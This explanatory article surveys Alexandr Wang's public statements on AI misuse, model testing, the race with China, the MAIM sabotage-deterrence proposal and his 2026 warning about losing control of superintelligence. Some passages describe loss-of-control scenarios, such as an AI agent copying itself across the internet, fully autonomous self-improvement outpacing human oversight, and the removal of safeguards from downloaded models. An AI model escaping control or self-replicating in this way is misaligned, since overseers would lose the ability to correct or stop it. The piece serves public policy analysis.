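# Alexandr Wang on AI risk, safety and catastrophic misuse

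## What has Wang said about bioweapons, cyberattacks and the testing of AI models?

Alexandr Wang is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the data company Scale AI and became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents were physicists at the nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2016, aged 19, he left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to start Scale with Lucy Guo. The company first labelled images for makers of driverless cars. Later it supplied training data to developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and sold them tests of their models. It also worked for the US Department of Defense. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to run Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's Muse models. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans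 in nearly every intellectual field.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass harm, especially through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off advanced AI systems. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

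### Testing as a military requirement, 2023

On 18 July 2023 Wang testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee on the use of AI in war. In the transcript, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he talks a great deal about testing and very little about misuse. He proposed a five-part plan, "AI Overmatch", for keeping the American military ahead of China's. Testing was the third part, after more money and better data, and Wang defined its purpose as making sure that models are "accurate, reliable, and uphold the DOD's ethical AI principles". He was concerned with the danger that a Pentagon system would fail or behave badly while the Pentagon itself was using it.

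When Representative Elissa Slotkin asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Wang first named Chinese investment in drone swarms and in radar that can jam American sensors. He said he also worried about deploying AI without proper guardrails, and that the answer was to make testing a standard part of military purchasing.

Representative Andy Kim came closest to the subject of misuse when he asked how AI would spread. Wang replied that it would match nuclear weapons in impact but was likely to be "ubiquitous". His example was Falcon 40B, a language model that the United Arab Emirates had just released for anyone to download. He was somewhat reassured that military applications need models trained on military data, of which he believed the United States had far more than China. That is a fair point about armies, but the need for military data would not stop a small group that wants to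 make a pathogen, because such a group would draw on published biology. Kim interrupted Wang to ask another witness, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, about rogue actors. Kitchen warned that AI would put automated malicious code within reach of many more people. Wang did not raise criminal or terrorist cyberattacks at the hearing, and he did not mention biological weapons in his oral testimony.

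He also showed little enthusiasm for discussing more distant dangers. Representative Ro Khanna mentioned Elon Musk's forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as broadly capable as a person, was five or six years away. Wang called AGI "an ill-defined concept" and said that predicting when it would arrive was often a way to distract people from the present. When Khanna asked whether some AI needed safeguards like those on nuclear technology, Wang pointed to the existing rules on classified data and said he did not know whether the country needed more.

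Near the end of the hearing, Representative Matt Gaetz asked for the core principles of the testing regime that Wang kept bringing up. Wang answered in a single written sentence, which the committee printed with the transcript. He said he looked forward to working on a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework but named no principles.

Wang (2023) gave some more detail that December in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*, addressed to a Senate forum on AI and national security. He used "risk-based" to mean that the rigour of a test should match the stakes of the use, so a program for office paperwork would face lighter checks than one that gathers intelligence. He asked Congress to write this approach into law, require testing before deployment and set aside $100 million for it. He argued that the Pentagon already tested nearly everything else it bought but had no such process for AI. He listed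 the benefits as value for taxpayers, limited bias and respect for the department's ethical principles. He did not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The same statement introduced Scale's new Safety, Evaluation and Analysis Lab, or SEAL (the company later changed "Analysis" to "Alignment"). The lab was to work with government bodies to develop test methods and benchmark datasets. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office chose Scale, on a one-year contract, to test and evaluate language models for military use. A year later the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models, took Scale on as an outside evaluator. These company actions are weak evidence of what Wang himself thought a terrorist might do with a chatbot.

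### A test of hazardous knowledge

In March 2024, a large team from Scale, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and several universities released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a test of hazardous knowledge. Wang is one of more than fifty authors on the accompanying paper, so it is weak evidence of his personal views.

The test consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing gets about a quarter of them right. The test measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. The specialists who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous kind or leads up to it, and they removed items they judged too sensitive to publish. The team also used the test to study "unlearning". They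 trained models to lose the hazardous knowledge by disrupting their internal processing of dangerous text while leaving their processing of ordinary text largely unchanged. Scores on the biology and cyber questions fell to near the level of guessing, and general ability mostly survived.

A high score shows that a model has background knowledge useful to someone building a weapon, but not that it can guide a novice through months of laboratory work, diagnose why an experiment failed or obtain materials. A good microbiology student would also do well on much of the biology section. A low score is more informative, because a model without that knowledge is unlikely to be much help. But if the low score comes from unlearning, someone might still be able to train the knowledge back in.

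WMDP is now outdated as a measure of the strongest models. Later tests aim to measure practical skill. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 includes troubleshooting questions that come up in laboratory work and are hard to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Researchers have also begun trials in which people with little training attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. These trials come closer to measuring how much a would-be attacker gains from using a model.

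### The 2024 interview

Wang gave a much fuller account of misuse in *National Security's AI Wunderkind*, an Intelligence Matters podcast interview released on 27 November 2024. He listed biological weapons among the possible applications of AI and called them a "concerning potential vector". He then described two unknowns on which he thought a great deal depended.

Wang thought the risk of misuse depended partly on how much computing power advanced AI would need. If it needed huge data centres, only large states would have it, and he thought their leaders would be cautious with one another, somewhat as nuclear powers have been. If a handful of chips were enough, every terrorist organisation could have it too. He called that "a much more complicated world", because even the United States would struggle to stop every misuse.

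The other unknown was whether developers can build lasting safeguards into a model. Wang asked whether this might be "technically impossible", in which case terrorists could remove the safeguards and use the model for biological or nuclear weapons. He left the question open. He had a new reason to raise it because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just reproduced OpenAI's newest kind of reasoning model, two months after its release, and planned to publish the result. Wang observed that commercial incentives were driving the spread of the technology.

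Wang's remedy was to measure specific capabilities. He found the general argument that powerful AI is dangerous "pretty uncompelling", since anyone can use these systems and see how flawed they are. As an example of the kind of finding he wanted from testers, he said that AI was "pretty close to being very dangerous" for biological weapons but perhaps nowhere near being useful for nuclear ones. Quoted alone, the remark about biological weapons can sound like a warning based on test results, but he followed it with "for example" and gave no data.

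Asked what government should do, Wang named two things as "table stakes": bringing commercial AI into the military and intelligence services, and measuring when models begin to create risks to society as a whole, such as those from biological and nuclear weapons. He thought the case for other specific rules was open to debate, though he expected guardrails to matter more as the technology grew more powerful. He did not give a threshold for unacceptable risk. If a test found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, he said, "we need to manage it", but he did not specify whether that meant delaying the model, restricting who could use it or keeping its weights private. Without an agreed response to a failed test, testing would provide information about dangerous models but do little to prevent their misuse.

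Wang said less still about cyberattacks. He listed offensive and defensive hacking among the uses for AI, chiefly as something states would want for themselves. He noted that an attack using AI might be harder to detect or trace than a missile launch. He did not describe how a criminal group might use a model or what would stop it.

At the end of the interview, he said that people should worry more about misuse as long as AI could not meaningfully improve itself. His November 2026 essay on superintelligence later superseded this view. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper he co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, contains more definite proposals for keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, though again the words are not his alone.

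By 1 May 2025, in an event transcribed in CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Wang had returned to military uses of AI. He described Scale's work with the Pentagon on a testing framework and placed himself between people who would never deploy AI and people who would deploy it everywhere at once. He called it reasonable to fear "unfit or immature AI systems in positions of great importance or power". This repeats the 2023 concern about whether a system is reliable enough for people who mean to use it well.

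### Selling what he recommended

Scale stood to gain from much of what Wang asked Congress to fund. In his Senate statement, Wang requested $500 million for preparing government data for AI, $100 million for testing, and $200 million for using AI within each of the military services. Scale prepared data, tested models and sold the military an AI platform, Donovan. In the statement, Wang announced SEAL directly after requesting a legal testing requirement, under the same heading. The Pentagon's testing contract followed about ten weeks later.

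Scale's independence as an evaluator was a second difficulty. Wang told the senators that Scale's products supported every leading language model, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, through training data, testing or both. Scale could therefore be testing models it had helped to train. Speaking to Intelligence Matters, Wang compared SEAL's public rankings to *Consumer Reports*, but that magazine buys the products it reviews and accepts no advertising from their makers. The difficulty grew in 2025, when Meta, whose models an evaluator would want to grade, bought nearly half of Scale. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board.

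Wang was open about his commercial interest in testing, and his statements to Congress describe Scale's business at length. In the 2024 interview he encouraged others to take up the work of measurement, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted a monopoly on it. The argument for testing also doesn't depend on him. The military tests its other equipment before use, and a buyer who skips that step with software that may invent facts is taking a risk, whoever points it out. Wang's interest weakens Scale's claim to be a neutral examiner more than it weakens the case for having examiners. It may also help explain why his proposals concentrated on testing systems the government was about to buy, where there was a customer, and dealt much less with what a stranger might get out of a public chatbot.

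### The June 2026 letter

Wang made his clearest public commitment on biological weapons on 4 June 2026, when he signed an open letter to American legislators. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Wang signed as Meta's chief AI officer and Scale's founder, alongside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is not among the signatories. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, described rival executives joining forces against a threat "that their own technology has helped create".

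Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online, and scientists have known for more than two decades that it can be used to reconstruct viruses. The signatories' request is narrow. They want Congress to require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of the machines that produce it, to check each request against sequences of concern and confirm that the customer is legitimate before shipping. Companies would also have to keep records, because an attacker could split a dangerous sequence into pieces that each look harmless, and investigators would need the order history to connect them. Many large suppliers already do all this voluntarily, and a law would extend the requirements to those that don't.

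Congress would have to act first, and the signatories urged it to do so in the current session. Suppliers and machine makers would then have duties, but AI companies would not. The letter contains no commitment to test models, restrict them or delay their release, so Wang and the other laboratory heads gave up little by signing it. Signing was also sensible, and the proposal partly addresses the problem he raised in 2024, because a check on physical materials works the same way whichever model gave the advice, including a downloaded one with its safeguards removed.

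The signatories wrote that AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedure in the virologists' own fields, but that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed". They saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode, and added that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

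Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article from the following month, describes the letter with much less care, as a warning about AI-derived bioweapons and a call for more safeguards. It also cites a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 AI risks. They estimated a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and gave the same estimate for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both figures assume efforts to reduce the risk; without such efforts, the estimates exceed 20%.

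The researchers counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so neither figure is the probability of an engineered pandemic. A severe cyberattack could pass the damage threshold without killing anyone. The two categories may well overlap, so the figures should not be added together to get 24%. Both figures are expert judgements about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to check them against. Signing the letter did not commit Wang to any of these numbers.

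### Misuse and the release of model weights

Misuse is most concerning when a developer publishes a model's weights. Axios notes that a laboratory can build guardrails into its own product, but someone who adapts a downloaded model in private can evade them. Wang raised much the same possibility in November 2024. He didn't add that developers should keep weights private until they know whether safeguards will hold, which seems the cautious conclusion. By then, Scale had joined Meta in building Defense Llama, a military product based on the Llama models that Meta released for download.

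Wang does not cite misuse in any of these statements as a reason to release or withhold Muse's weights. The interview predates the Muse models. The June 2026 letter, which he signed while running the division that makes them, is about orders for DNA and does not mention model weights.

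## How do his warnings fit with his call to win the AI race against China?

Wang described AI as a contest with China well before he wrote about superintelligence. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, he called AI "China's Apollo Project" and wrote that China had spent proportionally ten times as much as the United States on military AI in 2020.

### The letter and the Davos interview

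On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* with the message "America must win the AI war". It directed readers to a letter on Scale AI's website, in which Wang warned the president of "a new kind of technological arms race" and set out five steps toward winning it.

He began by writing that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He also objected to how Washington divides its AI budget. It spends roughly 90% on algorithms, while leading technology companies spend about 10% on algorithms, 60% on computing power and 30% on data. Wang wanted the government to move towards the companies' proportions and then outspend China on adoption. He also asked for a task force to review regulations affecting the AI workforce, for every federal agency to become "AI-ready" by 2027,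 and for a plan within a hundred days to produce the cheapest energy in the world. Some of this, like his requests to Congress, would have enlarged Scale's market.

In the fifth step, "Ensure safety without stifling innovation", Wang recommended testing frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for "unforeseen risks". He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write the standards for these tests, and other agencies to look for gaps in the existing rules. This matches the approach he had been recommending to Congress since 2023. But he did not mention biological weapons, terrorism, loss of control or any other specific danger in the letter, and he did not propose that a bad test result should stop a release.

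Wang was blunter in an interview with the news site Semafor. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang said the country needed standards to prevent major harms, then added, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." The quotation sounds more dismissive of safety without the remark about standards. But he still clearly ranked leadership above safety, which suggests he would have put leadership first if testing had begun to slow American companies down.

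Two days after the advertisement, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Wang told CNBC that the United States and China were in an "AI war". DeepSeek had released what he called an "earth-shattering model" on Christmas Day, followed by R1, a reasoning model he considered roughly level with the best American ones. Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025), a repost of CNBC's article, also reports his forecast that AGI would arrive in two to four years. He had told Congress eighteen months earlier that AGI was ill-defined, but he now defined it as a system that can use a computer as a highly capable remote worker would. The article does not mention safety, and the only testing Wang discussed was Scale's comparison of the models' performance.

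Wang also said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in breach of American export controls. According to Fortune (2025), he introduced the figure with "My understanding is", so he was stating a belief about a rival rather than reporting one of Scale's test results. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" but added no evidence. If Wang was right, this was a bad sign for efforts to control AI by controlling chips, an approach he and two co-authors proposed about six weeks later.

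### What *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes

Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They consider a country whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate everyone else, perhaps with new weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Wang and his co-authors expect the threatened country to try to stop the project in either case.

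The deterrence part of their strategy builds on that expectation. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, and the threat of sabotage would discourage such bids. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Wang and his co-authors think a version of MAIM is already emerging, and in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they predicted that it would become "the default regime". They also want governments to make it more stable by telling one another which projects they would find threatening, agreeing on a graduated series of responses, building data centres away from cities, leaving them unfortified against attack and allowing inspections.

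Nonproliferation, the second part, is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Wang and his co-authors worry mainly about biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would treat AI chips somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear weapons, with governments tracking where the chips are and who has them. Developers would guard model weights against theft and build safeguards into the models. The paper describes safeguards "significantly resistant to manipulation" as achievable, a more hopeful view than Wang gave in his 2024 interview.

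The third part, competitiveness, is closest to the January letter. It calls for the United States to make more AI chips at home, build up its drone forces and attract foreign AI scientists. It also proposes legal duties, including a duty not to lie, for AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf.

The paper describes several ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and governments might hand it more and more decisions because competitors who did so were pulling ahead, or an AI agent might get loose on the internet and start copying itself. The route that matters most for deterrence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Wang's November 2026 essay is about this process. The paper uses the term "intelligence recursion" only for fully autonomous research, not for research by people who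 use AI tools. Autonomous research could run at machine speed, so a lead of a few months might quickly become too large for rivals to close. Humans would also have little oversight while each system designed its successor. The process could therefore make one country dominant or leave nobody in control, and the paper warns that a government afraid of losing to a rival might accept a high risk of losing control.

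For these reasons, *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a state-run crash programme for superintelligence, a new "Manhattan Project" like the one a congressional advisory commission had recommended in November 2024. It argues that nobody could hide a project of that size, and that rivals would see the data centres, conclude that Washington wanted a monopoly and respond with hostile measures. The paper also rejects leaving AI entirely unregulated, which it does not consider a credible national security policy, and a moratorium, because states have no reliable way to check one another's compliance.

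### How deterrence would work, step by step

Suppose the United States is about to hand AI research over to thousands of AI systems, while China's best laboratories are several months behind. Chinese leaders will consider sabotage only if they believe those systems could turn a lead of months into a decisive military advantage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this is a safe assumption. They point out that capabilities may keep advancing gradually, that China could steal the finished model, and that countries could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks answers that automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one.

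China's intelligence services then have to find out, in time to act, where the project's data centre is and what its computers are doing.

Next, China threatens sabotage unless the Americans pause or admit inspectors. The threat works only if Washington believes it and would rather give up some progress than fight. American leaders might think China is bluffing, or worry that voters would see a settlement as giving in to blackmail.

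If Washington refuses, China could begin with a covert cyberattack that corrupts a training run or damages equipment. This assumes that the damage lasts, but developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if they notice a problem. David Abecassis makes that point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The essay is part of a series of individual authors' views, so it is not MIRI's official position.

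China's last resort would be to physically attack data centres. That option depends on the United States treating the strike as limited and not responding with a wider war, which is a lot to assume. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American government indicated in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be a graver provocation than a cyberattack.

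Even a believable threat might not deter a government, because the prize is so large. To use invented numbers, suppose a government values world dominance at 100 and the loss of its AI project at 5. It would gain on average by going ahead even with a one-in-ten chance of success. Abecassis identifies this problem in the MIRI essay, where he argues that delaying a project is a weak penalty when a government thinks its survival depends on finishing first. A rival would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. He allows that leaders' caution could help MAIM work, since they may refuse to risk a large loss even when the average outcome looks good.

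### Red lines and visibility

Progress in AI has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney all worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances by steps so small that none seems worth a war. A laboratory might let AI write some of its code, then most of it, and later let it choose the experiments. A government also can't easily forbid only the dangerous skill, AI research, because a model that improves at programming will usually improve at that too. Hendrycks has offered fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, but Abecassis thinks that is about the last point at which a rival could react.

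In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which Wang did not co-author. They argue that automated research can serve as a red line because most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals, for example, have indicated that they would use nuclear force in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the power grid.

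The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would recognise a national blackout, but research becomes automated gradually, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a rival had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they suggest that better inspection would let states agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis would go much further and draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor far more easily than the progress of a research programme. Countries would then have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

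*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, centers on the objection that a clear line is of little use if nobody can see a rival crossing it. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Foreign spies would know even less. Wang and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat and needs a credible threat to obtain inspections.

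Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and need little encouragement to watch AI. They also point to early work on verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They are right about that danger, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would work while each side is guessing at what the other is doing.

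### Dispersed computing and escalation

The critics also doubt that sabotage could stop a determined country. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American policy research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites, move it after an attack or put data centres underground. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. He also reports that American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises. He has yet to see this halt AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

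Hendrycks and Khoja point to the weaknesses of today's projects. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these problems would take time and money away from research. They also argue that MAIM can succeed without preventing superintelligence if it can slow a bid for dominance for some years while states build a more stable arrangement.

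*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently halting it. It also warns that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a rival would have no milder way to show that it was serious.

RAND's analysts are most worried about escalation. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and a misreading could start a war. Mazarr also thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by relying on the threat of striking first. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless.

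Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They think the danger of war comes from the pursuit of superintelligence, which rivals could treat as an act of war under any doctrine. Graduated responses would at least give the country racing ahead several chances to back down.

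Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse and fortify its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Which policy is safer depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. If automated research can produce a decisive lead within months, fortified data centres would protect a country's bid for dominance. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields. If he is right, no single advance would justify an attack, and fortification would reduce the temptation to launch one.

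### Can a country win without bidding for dominance?

The letter and the paper are compatible if winning means staying ahead in industry, research and military use without gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. Most of what Wang asked of Trump fits that reading. Training workers and organising government data would not alarm Beijing the way a secret superintelligence project would, and this kind of competition is the third part of the paper's strategy.

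But Wang's letter contains no such stopping point. He wrote of war and victory and asked for more spending on computing power and more energy, which a country needs both for ordinary AI and for a bid for dominance. Chinese analysts could not tell from the letter which purpose he had in mind, and by the logic of MAIM, they should not rely on American assurances either.

MAIM would also require Washington to leave American data centres vulnerable to sabotage and perhaps open to inspection, which Wang did not mention to the president. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. A president who took Wang's advertisement literally would have little reason to do so. The advertisement and the paper recommend many of the same policies, but the advertisement makes it harder to persuade Washington to accept the restraint on which the paper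 depends.

Wang's public language did not change after the paper came out. A month later, he opened his testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee by promising to discuss how the United States could "stay ahead of China" (Wang, 2025). In June, he described the two countries as "neck and neck", with China ahead in accumulating data (Combs, 2025, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data*).

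Wang's letter, interviews and testimony are his alone, so they are a better guide to his own priorities than MAIM, which he proposed with two co-authors. In them he talked about winning. The MAIM text does not show who contributed which idea, and Hendrycks was the one who answered the critics. Still, Wang put his name to its claim that a bid for dominance invites sabotage, so it is fair to hold him to it.

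By October 2026 he was also competing as an executive at Meta. That month he and Mark Zuckerberg gave a joint interview to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists a chapter called "Why AI won't be winner-take-all", though that title is the podcast's wording, not Wang's. Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would help Meta run better and build new things. He also recalled preparing to commit $100 billion or more before seeing the models, and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang said he wanted to build personal superintelligence.

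One state could gain a decisive military lead even if several AI companies prospered, for instance by taking control of the most advanced laboratory within its borders. But if the benefits of AI spread widely among countries as well as companies, there is less reason to fear the sudden monopoly that MAIM is supposed to deter, or to describe the competition as a war.

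## What does he now say about losing control of superintelligence?

On 22 November 2026 Wang posted an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving", in which he wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a system far more capable than themselves. A month earlier he had told John Collison that he wanted to build personal superintelligence. News outlets quoted the essay's main passages, and *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarised much of the reasoning that connects them. The argument below is pieced together from these press reports.

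Two days before Wang's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Wang began with this proof, which he took as the clearest sign of a significant change. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he credited it partly to "an alien mind that we don't understand". He traced the change to December 2024, when models began to excel at the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. He thinks models have since nearly solved coding and become powerful at hacking and at carrying out tasks on their own.

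He concludes that the scientific problems of making models more capable are probably solved. He writes that AI doesn't yet far outdo people everywhere because it lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not intelligence. By plumbing he presumably means the dull work of connecting models to the data, software and equipment they need.

Wang considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. He writes that models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", and he expects them to improve themselves in superhuman ways. They would also speed up research in biology, weapons and economics, and nearly every field could move faster than people can understand or monitor.

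Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He says society should not accept a "handover" in which AI systems take over decisions about society's future, by choice or by default. Nash (2026), in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer Sends Disturbing Warning*, notes that Sam Altman had used the same word the week before, when he warned of a "gradual handover to AI". Wang strongly believes that AI could instead give everyone more agency, but he thinks this probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

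He blames "a particular form of lazy thinking" for keeping the industry on that path. The lazy view is that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left. Press summaries differ on what he wants instead. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reports that he urged companies to prioritise safety, alignment and security, while Kanchwala reports that he told them to go beyond these. Kanchwala's version fits the quoted words better. Wang thinks a company can do all of this safety work and still fail to ask whether, and how fast, it should build superintelligence. He was not asking companies to do less of that work.

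Wang also wrote that what people do "over the next year" will greatly affect the future. In the quoted passages, he does not say that superintelligence will arrive within a year or that the industry must change course by then.

### Does success in mathematics carry over to AI research?

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the significant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, prime numbers deviate from their expected frequency about as little as possible. Mathematicians had tried to prove his conjecture ever since, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution.

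Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the organisation behind Lean and another mathematics body, the Mathlib Initiative, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Some early press reports still called it unchecked. But almost nobody can read it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes millions of lines of code and no accompanying paper in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000.

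Wang's evidence is sound, and "alien" is a fair word for it. But the proof shows what a model can do alongside an expert, since Alpöge said he had guided Claude before it began to leave him "in awe". The proof doesn't show that a model could have chosen the problem and managed the whole project alone, which automating *all* of AI research would require.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program like Lean can check a proof quickly and with little computation. A model can fail thousands of times and keep only the proofs that work. Some parts of AI research are similarly easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. Others are much harder, such as whether an idea that helped a small model will also help one that is very expensive to train. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) nevertheless argues from AI's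 progress on problems with checkable answers that systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

Wang wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". Perhaps it is easier intellectually, but an intellectually easier task can still take years of engineering and experimentation. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and the physicists could not have skipped them, however clever they were.

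More direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, which spent three months at Anthropic and published an assessment of how AI was affecting the pace of research there. Patel cites the assessment as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress dramatically at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their forecasts in response. Faster research at a company with many human researchers is still some way from the fully autonomous research that worried Wang and his co-authors in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

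The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is among the informed sceptics. The title of Naam (2026), *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is a reasonable question about a process that should feed on itself. Wang's list of remaining obstacles suggests part of an answer. Suppose a project takes ten weeks (the numbers are invented), with four spent on thinking and coding and six on waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project to six weeks, which is about 1.7 times as fast. To do much better, it would have to need fewer experiments or run them faster. A very good researcher might manage that, but proving a theorem is no evidence that an AI could, because a proof needs no experiments.

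Know-how may be a bigger obstacle than Wang allows. A commenter who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that he himself had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result. If models can't pick up know-how on the job as a new employee does, what they lack looks a lot like intelligence, and Wang is wrong to say that intelligence is no longer the gap.

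Even full automation might not produce an explosion. If each improvement to AI leads to another half as large, the total gain never exceeds twice the first one. If each improvement is larger than the last, progress accelerates until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder, which the Riemann proof does not measure. There is real evidence for Wang's claim that models will be clever enough to do AI research. His further expectation of runaway improvement is plausible, but nobody has established how those two rates compare.

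### Is "hard to imagine" an argument?

Taken literally, the phrase only describes what Wang can imagine, and few people a couple of years ago could have imagined a model helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But his remark that research could move faster than humans can monitor it is the start of a real argument.

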